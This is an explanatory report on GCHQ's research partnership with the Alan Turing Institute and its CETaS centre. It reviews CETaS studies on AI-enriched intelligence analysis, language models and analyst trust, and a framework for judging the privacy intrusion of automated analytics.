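# GCHQ's Partnership with the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS)

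## How the partnership began and what it consists of

The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the UK's intelligence, security and cyber agency. It is based in Cheltenham and gathers signals intelligence, which is information from other people's communications and electronic signals. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps UK organisations defend their computer networks. The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ and the Turing have worked together since 2015. Most public information about that work concerns the Turing's defence and security programme, which dates from 2017, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre that the Turing launched in June 2022.

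The Turing is a charity set up by five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and EPSRC, the research council for engineering and the physical sciences. According to the University of Cambridge, the initial funding was £42 million from the government over five years, plus £5 million from each university. The public record of the Turing's joint work with GCHQ is patchy, largely because academic researchers expect to publish while GCHQ does most of its work in secret.

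### Where AI enters the intelligence cycle

Intelligence services commonly describe their work as a cycle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a CETaS report (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), uses a version with four stages. The first is tasking, which means deciding what the government needs to know. In the second, collection, agencies such as GCHQ gather that information. In the third, assessment, analysts at bodies such as the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) combine the secret material with all other available information (hence "all-source assessment") and write judgements for ministers and senior officials. The fourth is dissemination, the delivery of the finished product to decision-makers. In practice, the stages can all run at once, with constant exchange between them.

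On this account, AI can be used during collection to translate intercepted speech, identify a speaker, or filter bulk data down to what a person should read. During assessment, it can search for trends and anomalies across more data than any team of analysts could get through. Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for anything that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. At either stage, the all-source analyst still has to weigh the AI's output against all the other evidence and tell the decision-maker about its limits.

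In 2026 The Alan Turing Institute was recruiting for AiTASHA, a £1 million EPSRC-funded project with four universities and unnamed government partners. It aims to build a system that recommends which existing data an analyst should look at first and which new data to acquire. Recommending new data is part of tasking and collection, so this newer project would cover more of the intelligence cycle than earlier work, and an AI tool would influence what the agencies look for next. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues more broadly that the cycle dates from a time when information was scarce, and that using AI to speed up its stages wastes a chance to redesign the whole thing. That may be right, but the Ministry of Defence's 2023 doctrine and CETaS both still use the cycle, so it remains the best guide to where CETaS's research is supposed to fit.

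### From an agreement in principle to a programme

The Turing announced a research partnership with GCHQ on 4 August 2015, less than two weeks after it began operating. In a short, cautious statement the next day, GCHQ (2015) said that the two bodies had "agreed in principle" to work together with the wider national security community. They would cooperate on training, and on research into data-analysis methods "that may be applied in open access and commercial environments".

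That wording separates the joint research from classified material only loosely, because a method for sorting a retailer's records will often work on intercepted records too, and GCHQ did not undertake to refrain from using the results. In ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research*, GCHQ's director at the time, Robert Hannigan, looked forward to its researchers working "with the best in the field" and to a chance to share and develop the agency's own techniques. The Turing's chair, Howard Covington, added that GCHQ's information security arm, CESG, would also advise the institute on the institute's own data risks. The University of Cambridge reported £10 million from another early partner, the Lloyd's Register Foundation, but gave no figure for GCHQ.

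The arrangement got a name and a director on 28 June 2017. Research Professional News reported that the Turing would collaborate with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence on data science, with Mark Briers as strategic programme director for defence and security. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, and Joint Forces Command, which ran capabilities shared by the three armed services, would also take part. The work would cover intelligent data systems, securing cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. The University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), the notice for a talk by Briers, lists work under way two years later on cloud security, Arabic sentiment analysis (using a computer to judge the attitude a text expresses) and "scalable MCMC", a family of methods for estimating probabilities by repeated random sampling. A security agency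 has obvious uses for the first two, while the third is general-purpose statistics that a university department might do anyway.

GCHQ set out its thinking on the ethics of AI in *Pioneering a New National Security*, published in 2021, and CETaS launched in June 2022. In August 2022, the Turing and MI5, the domestic security service, revealed that they had been working together since 2017. The Stack inferred that MI5 had been part of the defence and security programme from the start. The partners said they went public to allow "closer working" with the institute and its academics.

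The published list of partners had therefore been incomplete for five years. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) still describes a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence "and more recently MI5". "Recently" fits the date MI5's involvement was disclosed much better than the date its work began, though it might refer to a later formal agreement. Either way, an agency's absence from the Turing's public list is weak evidence that the agency is not involved.

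In 2025, the government pressed the Alan Turing Institute to do more for defence. By that year, defence and national security was one of three areas in which the institute was concentrating its work. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists three centres in this area. CETaS works on policy. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre, which Dstl funds, works on attacks against AI systems and misuse of AI, among other things. The third centre works on AI for cyber defence.

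### How the joint work happens

One early example is a Data Study Group. The Turing regularly runs these week-long events, in which researchers, many of them current or recent doctoral students, work on a real problem brought by a partner. C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a guide from Cambridge's data science centre, calls them "collaborative hackathons".

Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) describes a week-long event held under its partnership with GCHQ and the Turing. Dstl wanted to know whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in computer code, meaning flaws that make software less resilient or give an attacker a way in. About seventy researchers from universities around the UK attended, and Dstl staff gave them technical support. Dstl did not say how many of them worked on its problem, or what part GCHQ played in the event.

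The subject suits the format because there is plenty of public code with known flaws, which researchers can read without a security clearance (though Dstl did not say which data it supplied). A week is also about long enough to learn whether an idea deserves a proper project, but too short to build something an agency could rely on. Dstl wrote that it expected the results to find real-world use and to show where more work was needed, but it gave no detection rate and did not describe the methods the researchers tried.

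The programme contracts out longer pieces of work. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) sought outside experts for projects of three to six months on the security of AI models, their training data and their learning process. The contracts used the programme's own standard terms. The call listed open-access publications, so at least part of this work was intended for a public audience.

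Some of the institute's other work is much closer to the agencies. In September 2026 The Alan Turing Institute was hiring for Turing Integrated Research Engineering, a team with posts in Cheltenham that trains and deploys machine learning models and creates "next generation capabilities" for the institute's national security partners. Applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting, the level of clearance for regular access to top secret material. The duties include publishing prototype software and presenting to partners. The location suggests that GCHQ, which is based in Cheltenham, is one of these partners, but the advertisement does not name it.

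GCHQ and CETaS staff also publish together. GCHQ's chief data scientist and a CETaS researcher wrote *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (Adam C and Carter, 2024). They saw uses for language models as office assistants and in writing software, searching large bodies of text and drafting reports. For drafting, they compared the model to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs heavy revision. They did not expect anyone to trust a model with a finished intelligence report for the foreseeable future. These judgements concern the models of 2023 and are now dated. The article also makes one plain statement about current practice, which is rare in this literature: GCHQ was encouraging its cybersecurity analysts to look for vulnerabilities in code written by language models.

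Finally, GCHQ commissions research. According to the UK Government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, GCHQ and the JIO jointly commissioned the report by Hughes and colleagues, one of two CETaS studies of how analysts and decision-makers respond to AI.

### Fellowships and secondments

A fellowship or secondment would be the most direct way for people to move between GCHQ and the Turing, and details of many related schemes are public. GCHQ has run Research Fellowships for National Resilience, which Tech Monitor reported were worth £75,000 over six months, with no nationality restriction or security vetting. Swinscow-Hall's *Imperial cyber security expert announced as GCHQ Fellow* names one holder, Martín Barrère of Imperial College London. But GCHQ's partner in that scheme was The Landing, a Manchester organisation, according to Computer Weekly's *GCHQ seeks researchers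 to tackle deep fakes and misinformation*. The University of Oxford has announced fellowships supporting intelligence and security priorities, worth up to £250,000 over two years, with the research remaining in the public domain. One holder, Simon Birnbach, combines satellite images, vessel location reports and wireless signals to detect suspicious behaviour at sea. The Turing also places people in government for twelve months, but in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025).

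There appears to be no public record of a comparable fellowship or secondment scheme run jointly by GCHQ and the Turing. No title, start date or named holder seems to have been published, so this report cannot give subjects, funding amounts or publication terms for any such scheme.

EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), by an independent panel, recommended a staffing strategy that would set the proportion of employees to secondees, define who counts as a visiting member, and state how the institute manages conflicts of interest. The recommendation applied to the Turing as a whole and did not single out GCHQ. A few people have also worked for both government and the institute. George Balston, a deputy director of the defence and security programme, had an earlier government job developing analytical capabilities, according to RUSI's profile *George Balston*. Amy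 Harland, who co-wrote *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, was a senior visiting fellow at CETaS while serving as a Foreign Office diplomat.

GCHQ could still have seconded staff to the Turing. Its staff seldom appear under their full names (hence "Adam C"), so a secondee could work there for years without outsiders recognising them as GCHQ staff.

### CETaS

At its launch CETaS described its mission as informing UK security policy through "evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology issues". By summer 2026 The Alan Turing Institute was describing the mission in a job advertisement as "to strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights". According to the advertisement, CETaS advises the national security community on using AI effectively and responsibly, assesses threats and opportunities abroad, and helps to shape policy, for instance by studying public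 attitudes or advising on changes to the law. Its staff are researchers, technologists, and former policymakers and practitioners. New researchers must be eligible for security clearance, and the institute's government security partners may screen candidates before it makes an offer. Alexander Babuta was the director when Hughes and colleagues published in April 2024. He had earlier led a GCHQ-sponsored study of AI and national security at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, according to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta*.

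The centre publishes long research reports, shorter briefing papers and brief pieces of "expert analysis". techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) lists the first two publications, one on disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine and one, with RUSI, on open-source intelligence. For a later report on generative AI, the researchers interviewed more than fifty experts, according to Safe and Trusted AI's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024). University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network* lists autonomous cyber defence, AI security standards and biometrics as other topics, and advertises a mailing network that students and researchers can join free. Some reports have outside partners. SCSP and CETaS's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), written with an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, assesses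 how far current AI can help governments foresee geopolitical shocks. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026), Knack, Shute and Ashurst worked with a centre at Imperial College London to study what holds back the business of checking AI systems.

### What the announcements can prove

The announcements are good evidence that the partnership exists and of its stated purpose. GCHQ, the Turing, Dstl and the University of Cambridge all gave compatible accounts, and none had an obvious reason to invent a partner. But the same documents are close to worthless as evidence of what the partners built or what GCHQ then used.

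The most concrete tool in the 2024–25 annual report is *Smoke and Mirrors*, which creates a convincing imitation of a control system, such as a power grid's, runs malware inside it, and reports what the malware tries to do. In the annual report, "Andrew F", an official at the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, endorses the wider project. This links GCHQ to a specific piece of engineering, but it doesn't show that the tool has been deployed, and the Turing's researchers were still developing it. Hughes and colleagues, who had GCHQ as a client and interviewed people across the intelligence community, wrote that the maturity of AI use among government assessment bodies was "beyond the scope of this unclassified report".

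The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows that the institute's income from government contracts rose from £2.86 million in the year to March 2021 to £12.94 million in the year to March 2025, or from about 8% of its total income to about 26%. These figures cover all government customers, including civilian departments, and are not broken down by agency, so GCHQ's share could be most of that money or hardly any of it.

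## What interviews and an exercise showed about AI in intelligence analysis

Between December 2022 and April 2024, CETaS published four pieces of work on how analysts and senior officials might use AI. Most of their evidence comes from what people told researchers. Such accounts are a good way to learn what worries the people who would have to rely on AI, but they can't establish whether AI makes intelligence assessments more accurate. Richard Carter, a computer scientist who advises CETaS, co-wrote three of the four, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate authors would be.

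The most substantial study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (April 2024), examined how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence to ministers and senior officials. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government responded to a fictional scenario about election security. The intelligence in the scenario came from a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The researchers made up both the classifier and its outputs but kept the system technically plausible.

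### The standards AI has to meet

British intelligence analysts work to Common Analytical Standards maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which leads on training and standards for the profession. Under these standards, analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

These standards grew out of the Iraq war. In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. Butler wanted analysts to draw on a wide range of information, be open about how reliable their sources were, and challenge one another. The government created PHIA in response. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, put more responsibility on the decision-makers reading the intelligence,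 who had to understand how robust the evidence was and debate it collectively.

Analysts now have two standard ways of expressing doubt. The Probability Yardstick ties set phrases to ranges of probability, and the Analytical Confidence Rating shows how firm a basis a judgement has.

Hughes and colleagues base their central argument on the standard that analysis be "comprehensive". Analysts now have more data than they can read. If AI can find relevant information that other methods would miss, they argue, an analyst who refuses to use it leaves that information out and so breaches the standard. One interviewee thought this could lead to "intelligence failure".

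In the body of the study, the argument depends on someone demonstrating that AI produces insights that other methods cannot. The conclusion omits this condition, so choosing not to use the available tools is enough to put an analyst in breach. Hughes and colleagues offer little evidence that AI meets the condition in all-source assessment. They cite a US estimate from Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, but that estimate concerns time rather than insight. They also cite decades of research in which statistical tools improved human decisions, but that research comes from other fields.

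The other half of the argument is that AI adds kinds of uncertainty that the standards were not written for. A model's output is a probability, and models tend to get worse as conditions diverge from their training data (one cited study found this in 91% of cases). A complex model may also give no reasons that an analyst could check, which makes its conclusions hard to audit. Errors can build up when one model's output feeds another. Checking everything by hand may take up all the time that using AI saved.

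AI could even make an assessment less comprehensive. A model tuned to familiar patterns may, as Hughes and colleagues put it, keep searching the same haystack while the needle is in another. AI might therefore lead analysts to break the same standard that supposedly obliges them to use it. The argument supports testing AI tools more strongly than it supports adopting them.

### What the analysts and officials said

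The interviewees mainly wanted help with sorting and summarising. Under time pressure they already use only the sources that look most relevant, and AI would let them use more. They also suggested using it to compare secret reports with public sources, to estimate how accurate past judgements had been, and to argue against a draft assessment.

Interviewees generally thought that a finished assessment need only mention that AI had contributed. The analyst would deal with the error rates and give the reader a judgement, as happens now. One interviewee said that if a report demands any skill or interpretation from its reader, "it has gone wrong". Another worried that details about a particular tool would lead readers to give it too much weight.

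According to Hughes and colleagues, the senior officials in the exercise gave the AI-enriched intelligence much closer scrutiny than other sources usually get. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from interpretable sources. A minority asked how the developers had trained and evaluated the model and how it had performed in the past. The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to work out what had caused them. They were willing to start an investigation based on the classifier's output, but not to take high-stakes action on that output alone.

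The analysts expected their readers to take the assessment on trust, but the readers were unwilling to. This mismatch is probably the study's most useful result, and interviewing only the analysts would not have revealed it.

The exercise also showed that officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and that the others could not follow parts of it. One of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This is better evidence than most of the study contains, because the researchers watched it happen instead of relying on people's accounts of how they would behave. The same thing could easily happen in a real crisis meeting.

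The finding about events and causes is weaker. A classifier only labels things, and nothing in the published description of the exercise suggests that the officials saw an AI explanation of a cause and rejected it, so they may have held this preference before the exercise. The preference is still reasonable, because an analyst can often check whether something happened, while establishing a cause means ruling out the alternatives.

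Hughes and colleagues also describe only one group and one scenario. When they write that the officials scrutinised AI more than other sources, they are comparing the exercise with ordinary practice. A second group given the same intelligence from, say, a human informant would have helped to separate distrust of AI from the caution that any official might show before acting on a single report about an election.

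They acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them (the Hawthorne effect). This may well have exaggerated participants' caution, since few senior officials would want their colleagues to see them accept a machine's verdict without question, but that is my guess rather than a finding.

A bigger gap is that the study reports how much the officials trusted the intelligence, not how well they judged it. It therefore can't distinguish an official who wrongly distrusts a good model from one who rightly distrusts a bad one. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) got closer to real conditions by studying actual incidents involving trust in AI at work, but it also examined trust rather than the quality of people's judgement.

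### The recommendations and what followed

Hughes and colleagues proposed layered reporting to bridge the gap between analysts and officials. Every assessment would be readable without a technical background, and officials who wanted to know more about the model could ask for a technical annex. The proposal follows quite directly from the exercise.

They also suggested a way to simplify the technical detail. The analyst would start with several measures of a model's performance, such as its error rates, and information about where its training data came from. The analyst would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, which would produce a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would help the analyst choose a phrase from the Probability Yardstick and write the confidence statement.

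This matches how analysts already handle other sources, but it can hide a high rate of false alarms when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 videos are fake, and that a model labels 99% of the fakes and 99% of the genuine videos correctly. It will flag 99 fakes and 99 genuine videos, so half of its alarms will be false even though it is 99% accurate. An official deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to know that half of them are false, and a rating based on overall accuracy could easily leave that out.

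The other recommendations were mostly about who should do what:

- PHIA would write guidance on how to describe uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, and on when an assessment should mention AI at all.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy would work out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff would get basic briefings on AI and on how government checks it.
- Before high-stakes meetings that depended on AI-enriched intelligence, officials could attend a short expert briefing, which the JIO and the National Security Secretariat would organise.
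- A formal accreditation programme would set minimum requirements for AI systems, while each organisation would test whether a system suited a particular problem.

Hughes and colleagues found detailed policies on the use of AI inside the intelligence agencies, but no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI systems used within government. If they were right, the case for accreditation is strong. Several officials in the exercise said a formal scheme would help.

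The training recommendation aims to "build their trust" in assessments that use AI, which is odd because more trust is only an improvement if the assessments deserve it. The argument for training based on Covid-19 is better. The public inquiry into the pandemic heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs, and other ministers could have similar trouble with intelligence that relies on models.

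DIGIT, a technology news site, reported in April 2024 that the government would carefully consider the study's findings. There appears to be no public record of the study leading to PHIA guidance, a completed training analysis or an accreditation scheme. The government could do most of these things internally and would have little reason to announce them, so the lack of a public record isn't strong evidence of inaction.

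### What analysts need before they rely on a model

The 2024 study built on *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, which Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta published in December 2022. The 2022 paper focused on analysts, who work earlier in the process than the senior officials. The researchers consulted people in the field and concluded that machine learning would help most with sorting and prioritising large volumes of data.

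Analysts need to trust a model enough to use it, but not so much that they stop checking its answers. The usual remedy is to explain how the model reached its answer. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers found that technical explanations tended to be mathematical. These may suit data scientists, but analysts and oversight bodies need a different kind of explanation, so the researchers recommended fitting the explanation to the reader. They also wanted analysts to help test prototypes and their user interfaces, and data scientists to be available as a support service.

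Knack set a better target in her comments to UKAuthority than the later recommendation on training did. She spoke of giving users the right amount of technical information to keep an "appropriate level of trust" in the system, which could mean trusting it less. Finding that level would take an experiment in which analysts used some models known to be good and others known to be poor. Consultations can produce ideas for what to display, but they can't establish which display helps analysts catch more errors.

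### The language models of 2023, and what has changed

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the teaming report, and CETaS's next two pieces dealt with language models. In an article first published in July 2023, Adam C and Carter compared a model to a very junior analyst and listed what it would have to do before it could substantially change intelligence work. It would need to give sources an analyst could verify, explain what supported and contradicted its conclusions, take in new information as events unfolded, and reason through many steps using more than one kind of data. It would also have to resist tampering much better.

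*AI Spy*, a short reply on the British defence site Wavell Room, did not accept the comparison. It argued that language models would do far more than draft low-level reports and were starting to look able to "read people too".

Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, drew on interviews with experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. They thought the tools of the time were too unreliable for the highest-stakes work in national security, but could serve as "cognitive co-pilots" that made individual analysts more productive. They also warned that fluent writing makes a model seem more competent than it is, and recommended explicit on-screen warnings about accuracy.

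The study's interviews covered a wider range of people than the other studies did, but much of what the interviewees offered was prediction. More concrete evidence came from a test the study describes, in which Kenneth Payne, a professor, asked a language model to play an all-source analyst and consider whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data stopped before the invasion, so its answers could be compared with events. They described an invasion as risky and predicted that Russia would struggle with its long-term aims, which was roughly the middle of expert opinion at the time. That is a respectable result, but it comes from a single conversation about one war. Another answer, that Putin's beliefs and appetite for risk would matter, was so general that it could hardly have been wrong.

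The CETaS team tried a system that searches the web and compiles a dossier on a named person. The system detected when a search had returned the wrong information, and tried again with different terms. But when it found two follower counts for a celebrity, 2.6 million and 8.4 million, it did not identify the lower figure as several years old. Janjeva and colleagues thought a human analyst would have spotted this.

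They also built a simulated village of language-model agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision. After two agents talked about breakfast, one recorded that they had decided on pancakes and the other that they had eaten them. The simulation built on both versions, and its account of events became less and less consistent. This is a small example of the errors that Hughes and colleagues feared in chains of models. The same thing could happen to a more important record, such as an agent's record of who met whom.

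None of the four CETaS pieces reports a controlled comparison of analysts working with and without AI. The closest thing to one is a US military test that Janjeva and colleagues relay from Bloomberg. In that test, an AI tool answered a request for information in ten minutes, when staff could take hours or days. The result shows that the tool was fast, but not whether its answer was as good as the staff's would have been.

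Some of the technical judgements in these pieces quickly became outdated. When Adam C and Carter republished their article in January 2024, they listed live updating as a missing requirement, although OpenAI had announced in September 2023 that ChatGPT could browse the web and link to its sources. By 2026, searching for current information, citing it and working through long problems were ordinary features of leading models, so "extremely junior" is no longer a safe description of their abilities. The need to verify their work remains, because a model can link to a real source and still misread it.

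In CETaS's *Emerging Technology Trends to Watch in 2026*, Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) expected AI to become more autonomous during the year, so agents, a side experiment in 2023, are now much more central to the subject. According to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), CETaS argued in April 2026 that future advances would probably come from combining techniques and from specialised models, not from larger models alone. Adam C and Carter had suggested something similar for intelligence work, including hybrids of neural networks and formal logic.

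More capable models also change the analyst's job. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Dover describes the job as increasingly one of finding the machine's mistakes, and worries that analysts will lose skills as they hand work over. That loss would make the mistakes harder to find, since analysts who stop practising analysis will be worse at noticing when a machine does it badly. Dover also thinks that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by adversaries, which is a particular problem for intelligence agencies because their targets often have good reason to plant false information.

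### From interviews to a tool

AiTASHA is a Turing-led project to help analysts, the people CETaS had been interviewing, decide what to read first and what to collect next. It began at a week-long event where about 60 academics, government scientists and officials with problems to solve worked on AI for security decisions. AiTASHA was one of two projects that won funding there, according to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. Richard Walters of the Turing's defence AI research centre leads the project.

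Dstl describes the project as a two-year, £1.25 million project, while the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Warwick's *New research consortium will use AI to support national security analysts* both put the grant at £1 million. The most likely explanation is that research councils usually pay 80% of a project's full cost, and 80% of £1.25 million is £1 million.

The money will support four postdoctoral researchers, according to Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025). They will combine statistics and explainable AI with structured expert judgement, a family of methods for collecting and pooling experts' estimates. The project will also study ethics and how people work with the tools. All the partners stress that the software should complement analysts, not replace them, which is close to what CETaS's interviewees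 had asked for.

Recommending what to collect next carries a risk that Hughes and colleagues had already described. If a biased model influences which data an agency gathers, the new data will tend to share the bias, and the model's confidence scores will then rise. An analyst looking only at those scores would see an improvement. The researchers could test for this by having the agency collect some data the model had not recommended and checking whether the recommendations had missed anything important. They could also give the same cases to analysts with and without the tool and compare the results. Neither Dstl nor Cardiff University mentions plans for either test.

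## Frameworks for privacy and bought-in AI, and a survey of the public

An intelligence agency that uses AI to search personal data has to justify the intrusion into people's privacy, however well the tool works. How strong the justification must be depends partly on whether a machine reading someone's messages intrudes less than a person would. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, sets out both answers. It draws mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people in the national security community.

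### Whether a machine intrudes less than a person

One argument is that a machine intrudes less because it leaves less personal data for people to look at. It may also pick out targets more precisely, which would reduce collateral intrusion (intrusion on people of no interest to the investigation). The opposing argument is that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself intrusive, regardless of who or what does the processing. Ronja Kniep, whom Babuta and colleagues quote, goes further, arguing that analysing data with an algorithm intrudes more than a simple keyword search.

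The European Court of Human Rights has long held that collecting and keeping personal data can infringe privacy even if no person looks at it. English courts have been slower to find more than a minor interference. In a 2019 case brought by the campaign group Liberty, the government accepted that obtaining and keeping data interfered with privacy, but argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until the agency selected the data for examination. Liberty called this "dangerous and artificial". The two sides therefore disagreed about how serious the interference was before that point.

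Comparing a machine with a person only helps if a person would otherwise have read the same data, and often nobody would have had the time. Babuta and colleagues point out that AI may let an agency process material it previously had to leave alone, and that a machine's mistake can lead to action against the wrong person. A tool could therefore intrude less on each person and still cause more intrusion overall.

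### The legal tests

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most digital surveillance by public bodies. An agency may use these powers only when necessary and proportionate to protect national security or economic wellbeing, or to prevent or detect serious crime. Section 2 also requires the agency to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result. Judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired judges, decide whether to approve warrants. They belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of these powers.

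When someone claims that the state has violated their human rights, the courts use a four-part test that the Supreme Court set out in 2013, in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*:

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Would a less intrusive measure achieve the objective acceptably well?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

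The word "necessary" is ambiguous here. Some interviewees in a later CETaS study used it to mean that the objective was important, and others to mean that no less intrusive method was available. An official could easily show one of these and believe they had shown both.

The authorisation process concentrates on collecting data, but an agency may apply new analysis to the data long afterwards. As a safeguard, GCHQ already requires its analysts to write down why each search of bulk data is necessary and proportionate, and IPCO found these explanations adequate in its 2018 annual report. This works well when a person types in a query, but it is harder to see how it would work for a tool that continuously ranks everyone in a database.

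### How CETaS derived its privacy framework

In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) set out questions for officials to ask about any automated analytics, with or without AI. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they held interviews and focus groups with 14 people from government agencies and law enforcement, along with lawyers outside government. They asked participants to judge three fictional scenarios, and also drew on legal literature and earlier work by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, a small group of experts that Calder chairs.

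Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and included few academics. They also say that interviewees rarely or never mentioned how intrusion grows with the number of people affected, whether a tool was a prototype, what computing resources it needed, or the details of data volume. Yet all four subjects are in the framework, so it is best understood as the judgement of experienced advisers, with some help from the interviews. The questions may still be good ones, since practitioners may overlook things that matter, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether two teams using the framework on the same tool would reach similar conclusions.

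The framework is designed not to produce a score. Several interviewees, especially lawyers, disliked the idea of measuring intrusion, and one feared that numbers would create "false confidence". Calder had once hoped to quantify intrusion, but she said in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that she was no longer sure this would ever be possible, because so much depends on context.

### The six factors in an invented case

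In an invented example, an agency uses a tool to screen the records of 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are of real interest. The tool flags 99% of the people of interest and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 of the right people and 9,999 of the wrong ones, so only about one flag in 102 is correct. The agency now wants its officers to inspect the records of all 10,098 people flagged.

**Datasets.** Officials would first ask what the records contain, since inspecting 9,999 medical histories is far more intrusive than inspecting 9,999 entries in the electoral register. They would also ask whether the agency could start with fewer people. If it could narrow the pool to 100,000 without losing any of the 100, wrong flags would fall to 999. Finally, they would ask about the data used to train and test the tool. If those records were tidier than the real ones, the true rate of false alarms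 might well be higher than 1%.

**Results.** A flag that only leads an officer to look at a record is much less serious than one that leads directly to surveillance. The framework therefore includes questions about whether results will trigger more data collection, whether anyone will act on them without other evidence, and how the agency will report errors. Officials should also find out who the 9,999 wrongly flagged people are. If most of them belong to one religious or ethnic minority, the false alarm rate for that group is much higher than the 1% average.

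Officers would need about 1,683 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, to check everyone flagged at ten minutes a record. That might be feasible, but officers who expect 101 of every 102 records to be irrelevant may stop reading them carefully. The agency could add a second automated filter before the officers' check. This would spare many of the 9,999 people wrongly flagged from having a person read their records, but the filter might need more data about all of them. The framework includes questions about such chains of tools.

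**Tool design.** Janjeva and colleagues want officials to ask how much control users have over the tool's thresholds. If a stricter setting caught 90 people of interest instead of 99 but cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, about 1,000 people would be wrongly flagged. This would spare 9,000 people an inspection but miss nine more people of interest. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what those nine might do, so it can't be judged from the software alone.

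**Data management.** The framework allows agencies to keep training data longer than other operational data, and the 9,999 mistakes are valuable for training a better tool. An agency could therefore end up holding records on innocent people because its tool had wrongly flagged them, when the obvious step would be to delete the flag and any notes once an officer has cleared them. It should justify keeping those records separately, perhaps by showing that the next version flags fewer people.

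**Timelines and resources.** If the 100 may be planning an attack this week, the case for looking at all 10,098 records is strong. When there is no immediate threat, the agency has time to try something less intrusive first. But urgency also makes careful inspection harder, because the year's work has to fit into a few days.

The framework doesn't set out how the agency should weigh these answers, and the case law helps only in part. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal considered whether the force had struck a fair balance. It agreed that the effect on him was negligible, and held that scanning many other people as well did not give that effect more weight, as this was "not a question of simple multiplication". Bridges won his appeal on other grounds. According to Janjeva and colleagues, the court saw a material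 intrusion only where the system flagged someone and an officer then reviewed the match. By that reasoning, the 9,999 would count, but the 989,902 people the invented tool never flags hardly would.

Critics of this approach, such as the legal scholar Bernard Keenan, reply that scanning everyone places a whole population under surveillance, even if each person barely notices. The courts may continue to reject multiplying the intrusion on each person by the number of people affected when they judge fair balance. That number should still matter when an agency looks for less intrusive means, because a tool that wrongly flags 1,000 people is less intrusive than one that wrongly flags 9,999 and finds about the same number of suspects.

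One risk is that officials fill in the answers after deciding to use the tool. Janjeva and colleagues cite a warning in research that assessments made in advance can reinforce the assumptions behind a policy. Calling something "high risk" also doesn't make it lawful. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, criticised the use of "high legal risk" to describe data-handling failures that were unlawful.

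### Who has taken the framework up

The framework's main recommendation was that agencies should try it. The clearest sign of uptake is the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid*, which the overseer's Technology Advisory Panel published in April 2025. It builds on the CETaS questions and rearranges them by stage, from the first idea for a model to the use of its results. It also adds questions, including why AI suits the task better than simple rules, and whether more intrusion during training could reduce intrusion later.

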